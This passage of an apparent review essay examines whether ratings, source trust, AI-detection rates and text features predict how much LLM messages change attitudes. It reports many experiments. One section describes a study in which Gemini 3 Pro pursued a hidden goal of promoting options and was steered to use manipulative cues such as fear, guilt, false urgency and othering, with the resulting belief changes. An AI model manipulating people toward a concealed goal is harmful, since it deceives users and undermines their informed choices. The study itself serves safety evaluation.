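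The finding of rough equality may also be out of date. The meta-analysis covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and persuasiveness has varied a lot between models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points of attitude change. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

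### When the same people answer both questions

Comparing separate studies always leaves other explanations open. Asking the same people for both a rating and another measure of persuasion rules out most of them. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) did this in four of the seven experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which tested text by ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3.

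Participants read advertisements for an iPhone, a weekend in Rome or Nike trainers, or speeches calling for action on climate change. They rated each text on two statements, such as "This is a persuasive ad", and said how much they would pay for the product or donate to the politician. Willingness to pay is closer to what an advertiser wants than a rating is, but it isn't an attitude, and participants didn't have to hand over any money.

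The table shows how much better a text did when it suited the reader, in standard deviations of each measure. The figures for experiments 3a to 3c show how strongly responses to a text depended on the reader's personality or politics. Those for experiment 4 compare an advertisement tailored to the reader with a generic one.

| Experiment | Text and trait | Gain in ratings | Gain in money |
|---|---|---|---|
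| 3a | iPhone, openness | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 3a | iPhone, extraversion | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 3b | Climate speeches, political ideology | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3c | iPhone, extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3c | Climate speeches, political ideology | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Weekend in Rome | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Nike trainers | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Both measures favoured the matching text in all seven rows. The average gain was 0.24 for ratings and 0.17 for money, so the financial effect was about 70% as large. Ratings therefore matched the direction of the financial effect but probably overstated its size. However, the gain in money was larger than the gain in ratings for the climate speeches in experiment 3b and for the trainers. When everyone in experiment 4 saw both the tailored and the generic advertisement, the gains on the two measures were nearly identical (0.16 and 0.19 for Rome, 0.08 and 0.10 for the trainers).

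Experiment 3c shows the widest gap between ratings and money, and it had the strictest design of the three experiments that measured matching. Each of its 320 participants saw only one iPhone advertisement and one speech, so they could not compare versions and adjust their answers to fit. Matching raised ratings significantly but had no significant effect on money. The estimates are too imprecise to show that people liked the matching texts without being persuaded by them. For the iPhone, the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.47 for ratings and −0.19 to 0.27 for money, and these overlap so much that the true effects could be the same.

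Matz and colleagues suggest that money is a noisier measure. Extraverts were willing to spend more on the phone whichever advertisement they saw, and liberals were willing to donate more whichever speech they read. Such differences between people can hide a small effect of the text. This explanation is reasonable, and it means a larger experiment might have found an effect on money. But ratings could still overstate persuasion, particularly because the second statement in their rating measure asked readers whether the text had made them more interested. Graham and Coppock found that people answer this kind of question inaccurately.

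Hackenburg and Margetts also asked participants, after they had stated their views on the issue, whether the message would be most persuasive to someone similar to them or someone different. Those who had read a message tailored to them were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to choose someone "somewhat similar" (p = .001). So people could tell, to a small extent, that the tailored messages suited people like them, yet those messages changed attitudes no more than generic ones. This is a better example than experiment 3c of the two measures giving different results, because the sample was much larger and the generic message was, if anything, more effective. But the question was about who would find the message persuasive, not how persuasive it was, so a reader could truthfully answer that a weak argument would appeal mostly to people like them.

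Jiang and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside conversations. In their two chatbot groups, 166 people debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. Participants could mark its messages as persuasive. GPT-4.1 then labelled the tactics in each message and judged whether the participant's next message showed a change of position.

Logical arguments preceded a change of position 50% of the time, but people marked only 34% of them as persuasive. For questions about the topic, such as what the person thought of a particular point, the figures were 45% and 31%. Questions that pointed people to real organisations or sources preceded a change most often (83%), while people marked messages built on personal stories as persuasive most often (50%). If these figures are right, someone who used the ratings to design a chatbot would choose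 personal stories and overlook questions that point to real organisations or sources, even though those most often preceded a change.

These figures are unreliable for several reasons. They cover only the 73 people who reported a different opinion at the end, so they leave out every conversation in which the tactics failed. They also count any shift, including one away from the chatbot's position. The gap between 50% and 34% means little by itself, because slightly softening one's wording is a different threshold from marking a message as persuasive. Only the ranking of tactics is informative, and it depends on labels that human reviewers found to be about 73% accurate for tactics and 90% for changes of position. The tactics also weren't randomly assigned, so the chatbot may have asked about sources mostly when people were already wavering.

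One exchange suggests why people might call a message persuasive without changing their mind. The chatbot built a reply around examples the participant had given earlier. The participant marked the reply as persuasive, then restated their original view more firmly. GPT-4o was moving towards the user in many of these debates. Its position shifted by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the standard group and 1.5 in the tailored group, more than the participants' positions did. By the later turns, some of the messages people marked as persuasive may have agreed with them.

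### Comparing one LLM message with another

These studies can compare kinds of messages, such as tailored and generic ones, on both measures. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the higher-rated of two particular LLM texts also changes attitudes more, because none of them reports both an average rating and a persuasive effect for each of many LLM texts.

Matz and colleagues come closest, because everyone in experiment 3a saw the same four iPhone advertisements and everyone in 3b saw the same five speeches. In principle, one could check whether the best-rated speech also attracted the largest donations. But with five messages, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant. The ratings and donations also came from the same people, which can itself create a correlation. Chang and colleagues' sombre and humorous ChatGPT texts add only one more comparison,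 and its result counted against ratings as a measure of persuasion.

Larger experiments have a different problem when an LLM writes a new message for each participant. Each text then has only one reader, so researchers cannot separate the message's effect from that person's existing views. Other people could still rate the stored texts afterwards, and thousands of messages might make up for the noise. About 7,700 people read a message in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points and the messages' true effects had one of 5 points, the noise ceiling would be about .16. A true message-level correlation of .5 between ratings and effects would then appear as about .08, which 7,700 texts are easily enough to detect. But the effects of texts that one model writes from nearly the same instructions probably vary much less. If their true effects had a standard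 deviation of only 1 point, the observed correlation would fall below .02, and detecting it would take more than 25,000 texts.

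## Do trust in the source and failure to spot an AI show persuasion?

Source credibility and detection accuracy are useful proxies only if people are easier to persuade when they trust the author or don't notice that it is an AI. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. In these experiments, an AI label often lowers ratings, but its effect on how much the text changes attitudes and beliefs ranges from no detectable difference to a reduction of almost half.

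### What credibility scales measure

Credibility has several parts, and few studies measure them all. Chang and colleagues gave smokers six pairs of opposites that covered both expertise and honesty. Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, asked only about trust, with statements such as "I have confidence in AI". Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, asked people who had debated a chatbot how neutral it was. Noels and colleagues describe other studies that measured competence, empathy or fairness. In one of them, people negotiating a phone plan found an LLM agent fairer than a scripted one, even though they agreed to higher prices with the LLM.

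Dual-process theories of persuasion, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, are the usual explanation of why credibility should help. They hold that people weigh the arguments when they care about a topic and have time to think, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as "experts are usually right". The author's identity should therefore matter most to readers who give the arguments little thought. Ballot and colleagues also cite a newer theory that predicts nearly the opposite, in which people who want an accurate answer treat the source as extra evidence. This can be sensible. For example, few readers can check a figure on vaccine side effects themselves, so it is relevant whether a doctor or a chatbot supplied it.

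### Ratings under an AI label

Karinshak and colleagues randomly assigned online workers, 1,496 of whom remained in the final sample, to read one pro-vaccination message by either GPT-3 or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A label credited the message to the CDC, a doctor or AI, whoever had really written it, and some readers saw no label. The table gives the average rating of the messages' effectiveness, from 1 to 5:

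| Label | Messages by the CDC | Messages by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| Doctor | 3.45 | 3.47 |
| AI | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| None | 3.42 | 3.61 |

The AI label lowered ratings of GPT-3's messages by about a third of a standard deviation compared with no label, but made almost no difference to ratings of the CDC's messages. A general dislike of AI authors should have lowered both, so the label may have drawn readers' attention to something in GPT-3's writing.

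Trust in a source did not predict these ratings well. Participants trusted doctors most (3.98 out of 5), then the CDC (3.77), and AI least (3.10), but they did not rate messages credited to doctors significantly higher than those credited to AI or to no source.

Attitudes to vaccination were similar under all the labels, but this is weak evidence that labels don't affect attitudes. On a nine-point scale, readers of GPT-3's messages were 0.42 points less favourable with an AI label than with no label. Each group had fewer than 200 readers, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 0.9 points less favourable to almost no difference.

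AI labels also go with lower ratings on other subjects. Teigen, Madsen and George (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, labeled arguments about health, finance and politics as coming from a human, a human expert, an AI or an expert AI. Readers found arguments with either AI label less persuasive than those with the matching human label. Beckmann, Link and Bachl, in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, found that Germans rated medical experts' arguments for flu vaccination higher than an AI's, particularly when they knew the source. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers distrust such headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assume that the AI wrote them without human help.

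When readers rate a text lower if it is labelled as AI-written than if it is labelled as human-written, they may be marking the human up rather than the AI down. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, could tell the difference because some of their participants rated texts without knowing who had written them. A summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) reports that these participants preferred text that an AI had written or edited to text that humans had. Learning that a human expert had written a text raised its rating, which narrowed the AI's lead, while learning that AI was involved left the rating unchanged.

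Teigen and colleagues did not test unlabelled arguments, so their result could have the same cause. But GPT-3's vaccination messages were rated lower when labelled as AI-written than when unlabelled, so readers probably both mark down text labelled as AI-written and favour text labelled as human-written, depending on the text and the subject.

### Attitudes and beliefs under an AI label

According to Noels and colleagues, Böhm and co-workers found that people rated the author of advice on personal and societal problems as less competent when told it was an AI, but were just as willing to follow the advice. In a study of legal advice, however, Schneiders and co-workers found that people were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but that this preference disappeared when they did.

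*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for political attitudes. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They randomly credited the message to "an expert AI model", to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

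| Label | Average rise in support | Rated accuracy of the message (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise in support by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of the rise. The comparison between the AI and human labels is less conclusive. Its interval runs from −2.9 to 0.8, so support may have risen up to about a quarter less with the AI label. Every group read a message, so some of the rise may have happened without one, but that should affect all three groups equally.

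The label in this experiment didn't lower the rated accuracy of the messages either, so the experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that AI labels lower ratings but leave attitudes unchanged. Part of the reason may be that the label called the AI an expert, and in the published version Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their results may not apply to AI labels without the word "expert". But in the study by Teigen and colleagues, calling the AI an expert did not eliminate the difference in ratings.

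The result is also hard to reconcile with dual-process theories, which predict that readers rely most on shortcuts when their views are weak. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which most people had weak views. But participants had to tick a box confirming that they had read the message carefully, so they may have thought harder about it than someone scrolling through a news feed would.

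Experiments with conversations have produced conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people argue with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100. Whether the researchers had introduced the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert" made no detectable difference.

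Ballot and colleagues used a similar procedure for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the debater. Confidence fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 points among people who believed their opponent was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, which people care about personally, and that people have become warier of LLMs. Another likely reason is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their opponent was human, which left about 182 in the human-label group. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters in their main analysis. The 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they could still have been harder to persuade. If their confidence had not fallen at all, the average fall for the whole group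 would have been

182 × 12.9 / (182 + 87) ≈ 8.7 points

which is only 1.7 points more than under the AI label. If they had moved half as far as the others, the gap would have been 3.8 points. The human label probably did help, but by less than the published gap of 5.9 points.

*Artificial Influence?*, which tested whether LLMs could make 1,690 Americans less certain of false or unsupported beliefs, may reconcile some of these results. Boissin and colleagues report that the LLMs' corrections worked better when credited to a human expert, while the study's researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press (*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*) that the AI label did not seem to be a hindrance. Both can be true if people give extra weight to human experts without marking AI down, as Zhang and Gosline found for ratings.

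Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

### Damaging trust on purpose

An "expert AI" label may not change trust much. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a direct attack on the AI's credibility. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, a randomly chosen quarter read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician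 from the other party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who saw this warning. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). It also lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

This is strong evidence that credibility can affect persuasion, because the warning was randomly assigned. Yet people who had just read that the chatbot was biased against them still changed their views almost three-quarters as much as everyone else. They also wrote and argued more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only inattentive readers care about the source.

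Lowering people's trust in a source doesn't always reduce its influence on them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on readers' reasoning. The warning would have seemed effective if the researchers had measured only trust.

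### When trust is a result of persuasion

Many studies measure trust after the message and report that it mediates persuasion. Noels and colleagues describe two examples. Chen and colleagues concluded that a shopping chatbot's recommendations influenced buyers through trust, and Metzger and colleagues concluded that authoritative language makes people trust an AI more and therefore accept its messages.

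But people may trust a source because it has persuaded them. Potter and co-workers had people discuss the 2024 US presidential election with an LLM. Those it persuaded tended to become more favourable towards AI, while those who resisted became less favourable. A pleasant conversation could have both persuaded people and improved their view of AI, so the study doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, it shows why a correlation between trust and persuasion after a conversation can't establish which came first.

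The debates about COVID-19 show how large the problem can be. Ballot and colleagues estimated that the human label made opponents seem more neutral by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of neutrality went with a 5.65-point larger fall in confidence. Multiplying the two gives

0.68 × 5.65 ≈ 3.8 points

or about two-thirds of the gap between the human and AI labels. As in Ma and co-workers' vaping trial, the weak point is the second number, which comes from comparing people who found their opponent neutral with people who didn't. A person who came round to the opponent's view would naturally call it objective, and a person who didn't might call it biased. If that explains the whole link, perceived neutrality persuaded nobody.

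Adjusting for trust can mislead in another way. When Karinshak and colleagues adjusted for it, messages with an AI label went from the lowest effectiveness rating to the highest (3.61, compared with 3.46 for the CDC label and 3.27 for doctors). They concluded that distrust of AI explained the original low ratings.

The adjustment compares people who gave their source the same trust score, say 3.6. That score is high for AI and low for a doctor, so the comparison is between people who trust AI more than most and people who trust doctors less than most. The first group will include more people who give high scores to everything. Their scores would make the AI-labelled messages rate highest even if trust had no effect on the ratings.

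Asking about trust before the message means persuasion can't change the answer, but trusting people may also be easier to persuade for other reasons. Randomly assigning some people to see a warning about political bias, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did to lower trust, avoids both problems, though the warning may also make people angry or defensive.

### Spotting an AI and spotting a falsehood

Recognising AI-written text and recognising false text are separate skills, and being good at one needn't help with the other, because AI-written posts can be true and human-written ones false. According to Noels and colleagues, participants in Spitale and co-workers' study of social media posts were better at spotting falsehoods than at spotting AI authors.

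Of the two, falsehood detection is closer to a measure of persuasion. Someone who judges a false post to be true has stated a belief, but may have held it before seeing the post. Borah and co-workers came closer to measuring a change in belief. They found that people judged rumours and headlines less accurately when they also saw LLM-written statements for and against them.

Learning that a text is misleading doesn't necessarily cancel its influence. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a correction reduced a misleading article's influence on reasoning, but eliminated it only when combined with an advance warning.

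People may fail to spot an AI author because they assume that any text is by a human unless something makes them doubt it. Bai and co-workers reported that about 94% of the people who read a GPT-written political message thought a human had written it, but this may be weak evidence about the writing. Someone who always answers "human" will be wrong about every AI text and still score 50% on an even mix of AI and human texts. Researchers therefore need to know how often people answer "AI" for both kinds of text.

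The answers also depend on how and when researchers ask. Gallegos and colleagues showed people an unlabelled GPT-4o message in July 2024 and asked them directly who wrote it, with "Not sure" as an option. They found that 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Some people may not have considered who wrote the message until they were asked. Long found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that audiences did not suspect AI involvement in professional-quality health messages when nobody disclosed it, but that revealing it afterwards seriously damaged trust in the source.

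The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues can also show whether detection matters for persuasion. Only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message when it had no label, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label accepted it. If the label affects persuasion only by changing what people believe about the author, the effect of that belief is the label's effect divided by the share of people whose belief it changed:

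0.11 / (0.946 − 0.31) ≈ 0.2 points

Readers who knew about the AI were persuaded about as much as those who mostly didn't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 3.1 points, compared with an average rise in support of more than 9 points.

An AI's message can also go undetected and persuade no one. Passing as human only makes it comparable to human messages, most of which persuade few people, as Hewitt and colleagues' analysis of campaign advertisements shows.

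### Comparing people by what they guessed

Comparing readers who guessed "human" with readers who guessed "AI" doesn't reliably show how detection affects persuasion. Readers weren't randomly assigned to their guesses, and the same things that make a text persuasive may affect what they guess.

Suppose that 100 people read the same AI message, and that their beliefs about its author make no difference to how far it moves them. Half find the message impressive and move 15 points towards its position. The other half find it dull and move 5 points. Of the impressed readers, 80% guess that a human wrote it, compared with 40% of the bored ones. The average changes are then

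- guessed "human": (40 × 15 + 20 × 5) / 60 ≈ 11.7 points
- guessed "AI": (10 × 15 + 30 × 5) / 40 = 7.5 points

A researcher who compared these groups would conclude that failing to spot the AI adds about 4 points of persuasion, when it adds nothing.

Salvi and co-workers found the opposite pattern in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards that opponent's position than people who believed they were debating a human. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine. But some may have changed their minds first, then decided that an opponent who argued so well must be an AI.

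Boissin and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in belief change between people who took their partner for an AI and those who took it for a human. Among people whose partner was introduced as an "expert", 45% later described it in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The researchers warn that the comparison of belief change, too, can't establish cause and effect, because people formed their view of the partner during the conversation.

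The same problem arises when researchers exclude people who don't believe a label. When Gallegos and colleagues removed 57 such people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, the human label's advantage grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points (p = .063). Some of the 57 may have doubted the "policy expert" label because the message didn't persuade them, and removing them would raise the group's average. The 1.0-point figure is more trustworthy because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group.

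## Can features of the text show how persuasive it is?

Unlike trust scores and guesses about authorship, text features such as sentence length or the number of factual claims can be measured without readers. A feature works as a proxy only if messages with more of it change attitudes more, and most features that researchers have checked fail this test. The two clearest exceptions are the number of checkable claims an LLM makes and whether its message is coherent and on topic. Even for these, it is unclear how much of the attitude change the feature itself causes.

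### How researchers extract features

Readability is among the easiest features to calculate. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 8, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade level of about 14. Researchers usually assume that people take in more of a text when it is easy to read. But the formula doesn't measure how the text is organised, so shuffling the sentences would not change the score.

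Other features require word lists, trained classifiers or an LLM:

| Feature | How researchers extract it | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Average length of words and sentences | How easily people can follow the argument |
| Sentiment and emotional wording | Share of words that appear on a list of positive, negative or emotional words | How far the text appeals to feelings |
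| Moral wording | Share of words on a list, or a score from a trained model | How far the text appeals to values such as fairness or authority |
| Rhetorical strategies | A classifier labels passages, for example as offering evidence | How much the author uses recognised techniques |
| Factual claims | An LLM or a fact-checker counts the checkable statements | How much information the reader gets |

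Word lists ignore context. A list may count the word "death" as fearful in an argument about assisted suicide, even if the argument is calm. Two studies can also both report on "moral language" but measure it differently, one by counting words from a list and the other by using a trained model.

Some text features are scored for purposes other than measuring persuasion. Noels and colleagues describe how Calle and co-workers scored texts for "clout" and "authenticity" to find the prompt whose anti-smoking messages most resembled those of experts. A good score shows that a message resembles the experts' messages, which may or may not work.

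Features also tend to change together. According to *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), instructing LLMs to persuade through emotion can make their language more cognitively complex. A researcher who compared emotional texts with rational ones could therefore easily mistake an effect of complexity for an effect of emotion.

### More moral language, or less?

Studies disagree on how LLM text differs from human text. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) found that arguments by Claude 3 Opus used more moral language and more complex grammar than human ones. If the two sets of arguments were about equally persuasive, as the title indicates, either these features made little difference or something else offset their effects.

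Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, compared professional fact-checkers' articles on 1,498 false claims about COVID-19 with articles that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote on the same claims. The LLM articles used less moral language, scoring lower on appeals to authority and fairness. They also scored lower on certainty and on three persuasive strategies (citing evidence, establishing credibility and stressing impact), and were harder to read according to readability formulas.

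These measures strongly favored the fact-checkers' articles. But when 99 Americans compared five pairs of articles each, they found the LLM's article more persuasive in 61.8% of cases and the fact-checker's in 29.1%. They did not know that an AI had written any of the articles. They also found the LLM's language clearer in 62% of cases, despite its worse readability scores.

The studies by Carrasco-Farre and by Zhou and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because one examined arguments for a position and the other corrections of false claims, with different LLMs and different human authors. Both found the LLM text more complex, but that doesn't hold generally. Palmer and Spirling found an open-source LLM's political arguments easier to read than human ones, and Jones and Bergen cite work by Bai and colleagues in which LLM arguments were more logical and factual. Style may depend so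 much on the model and the task that there is no typical LLM style to measure.

The low strategy scores in the fact-checking study may also be partly due to length. The human articles averaged 765 words and the LLM articles 335. To limit the influence of length, Zhou and colleagues scored each paragraph separately and gave the article its highest paragraph score. But a longer article has more paragraphs, so it has more chances of a high score. If paragraph scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of five only 1.16, even if both authors write in the same style. For the test with readers, the researchers chose human articles of 250 to 400 words so that each pair was similar in length, and the human articles may have had less of an advantage in strategies there.

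A regression on the pairs that readers saw avoids most of this problem, and the strategy scores still didn't predict which article people found more persuasive. For each extra point in the LLM article's evidence score relative to the human one, the odds that readers found the LLM article more persuasive rose by about 7% (95% interval from a 10% fall to a 26% rise). The only feature the researchers report as significant was authority-related language. Readers were more likely to find the LLM's article persuasive when it used less of this language than the human's. With about 18 features in the analysis, chance alone would produce about one such result.

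When asked for their reasons, readers praised the LLM articles' focus, neutral tone and reputable-looking sources, though some of those sources may not have existed. They described some human articles as angry or accusatory. None of the features in the analysis directly measured focus or organisation. The study also didn't record whether either kind of article corrected a false belief, so it shows only that two proxy measures gave conflicting results.

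### DeepMind's count of manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared a set of text features with changes in belief and behaviour. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, of whom 3,603 discussed public policy, 3,309 chose between investment funds and 3,189 chose between dietary supplements.

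Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, for at least five turns. In the *explicit steering* group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit steering* group, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

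The eight cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging an out-group), making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt their environment, such as the news or other people.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The table shows the percentage of eligible people whose beliefs changed, and the adjusted p-value for the difference between the two kinds of steering:

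| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards | p, explicit vs non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | .793 |
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | .400 |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | .016 |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | .443 |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | .025 |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | < .001 |

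An LLM judge searched for the cues only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only on that subject. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. So the manipulative prompt more than tripled the rate of cues without significantly changing people's policy beliefs or actions. About 40% agreed to sign a petition after explicit steering and 39% after non-explicit steering, and 15% donated in both groups.

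This is good evidence that counting cues can greatly exaggerate the difference between two prompts' effects, but weaker evidence that the cues have no effect. The 95% interval for the difference in flipped policy beliefs runs from about 3 points in favour of non-explicit steering to 10 points in favour of explicit steering. Explicit steering also did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes across the three domains, including the six behavioural ones. These outcomes are not independent, because each person contributed to several, but the pattern suggests a small advantage that the policy experiments were not large enough to detect.

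Explicit steering had clearer effects on beliefs in finance and health. The share of people whose beliefs it strengthened was 7 percentage points higher in finance and 9 points higher in health, and the share whose beliefs it flipped was 14 points higher in health. None of the behavioural differences was significant in either domain. Nobody counted cues in these conversations, so the results can't show that manipulation produced the extra belief change.

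In health, another plausible explanation is that the non-explicit prompt produced worse conversations about supplements. People rated the model's knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 under explicit steering and only 2.78 under non-explicit steering, whereas in policy the ratings were almost equal (4.36 and 4.32). Worse conversations would also explain why the non-explicit prompt strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

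King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health, and cautions that laboratory results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The health finding compares the AI with the cards, which were presented as reviews from supposed focus groups and were unusually persuasive. In absolute terms, explicit steering flipped more beliefs about supplements than about policy.

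### Why some cues went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether the presence of each cue in a policy conversation correlated with a change in the person's belief. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while othering and doubt in the environment correlated with more. No cue correlated significantly with behaviour. With roughly 1,000 to 1,350 AI conversations for each belief outcome, even a correlation of about .06 would be statistically significant, so a significant cue may still be a poor predictor. The judge's mistakes could also hide real links, since it was 95% accurate on clear cases but only 57% on a set of mostly borderline ones.

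Someone designing a safety test might conclude that fear appeals backfire and that othering works. But the model chose its cues during the conversation, and may have chosen them in response to the person. Suppose it talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones. Without a fear appeal, 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds, and a fear appeal raises either figure by 5 points. If the model uses fear with 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones, the shares who change their minds are

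- with a fear appeal: (20 × 65% + 80 × 25%) / 100 = 33%
- without one: (80 × 60% + 20 × 20%) / 100 = 52%

Fear appears to subtract 19 points when it actually adds 5. The positive correlations could mislead in the same way. Blaming an out-group may be easier when arguing about some policies than others. If people's views on those policies are also easier to change, othering will correlate with belief change even if it doesn't cause any.

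### Staying on topic

Two sets of experiments on political persuasion did find text features that correlated with attitude change. In the first, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 LLMs of very different sizes write 720 messages, then tested the messages on 25,982 Americans (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024). A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, and the researchers wanted to know why.

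The researchers measured length, variety of vocabulary, Flesch–Kincaid readability, and the shares of moral and emotional words. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, but a "task completion" score did. The score ran from 0 to 3, with one point each for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size was no longer a significant predictor of persuasion.

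The task completion score may not capture a cause of persuasion. The researchers warn that they did not randomly assign model size or task completion, and that they had not planned this analysis in advance. Larger models may also write better arguments in ways that nobody scored. A causal effect is still plausible, since a garbled message, or one that argues for the wrong side, is unlikely to win people over.

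The score is also of little use for comparing good models, because the two most advanced ones, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both got the maximum of 3. The true effects of individual messages still varied with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points after accounting for the model and the issue. Some of that variation probably comes from weak models that wrote one sensible message and one useless one. A campaign choosing between competent messages would want to predict the rest, but none of these features has been shown to do so.

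### Counting factual claims

In their British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the LLMs one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values). Emphasising facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing did worse than the simple prompt, which is another reason not to treat moral language as a sign of persuasive text.

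The team then used GPT-4o, together with professional fact-checkers, to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. GPT-4o's counts correlated at .87 with the fact-checkers'. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with an average correlation of .77 between claims and policy support. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

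This correlation compares strategies rather than people, which avoids the error O'Keefe identified in research on ratings. But it covers only eight strategies, so its 95% interval is wide (.09 to .99). A broader analysis of all the randomised conditions, including different models and training methods, is more convincing. It found that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among models that their developers had fine-tuned.

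The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. In one experiment, a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For open-source LLMs, this added 2.32 points of attitude change but only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for 0.35 points, or about 15% of the gain. The chosen replies must have been more persuasive for other reasons, unless claims matter far more in that setting than in the comparison of strategies.

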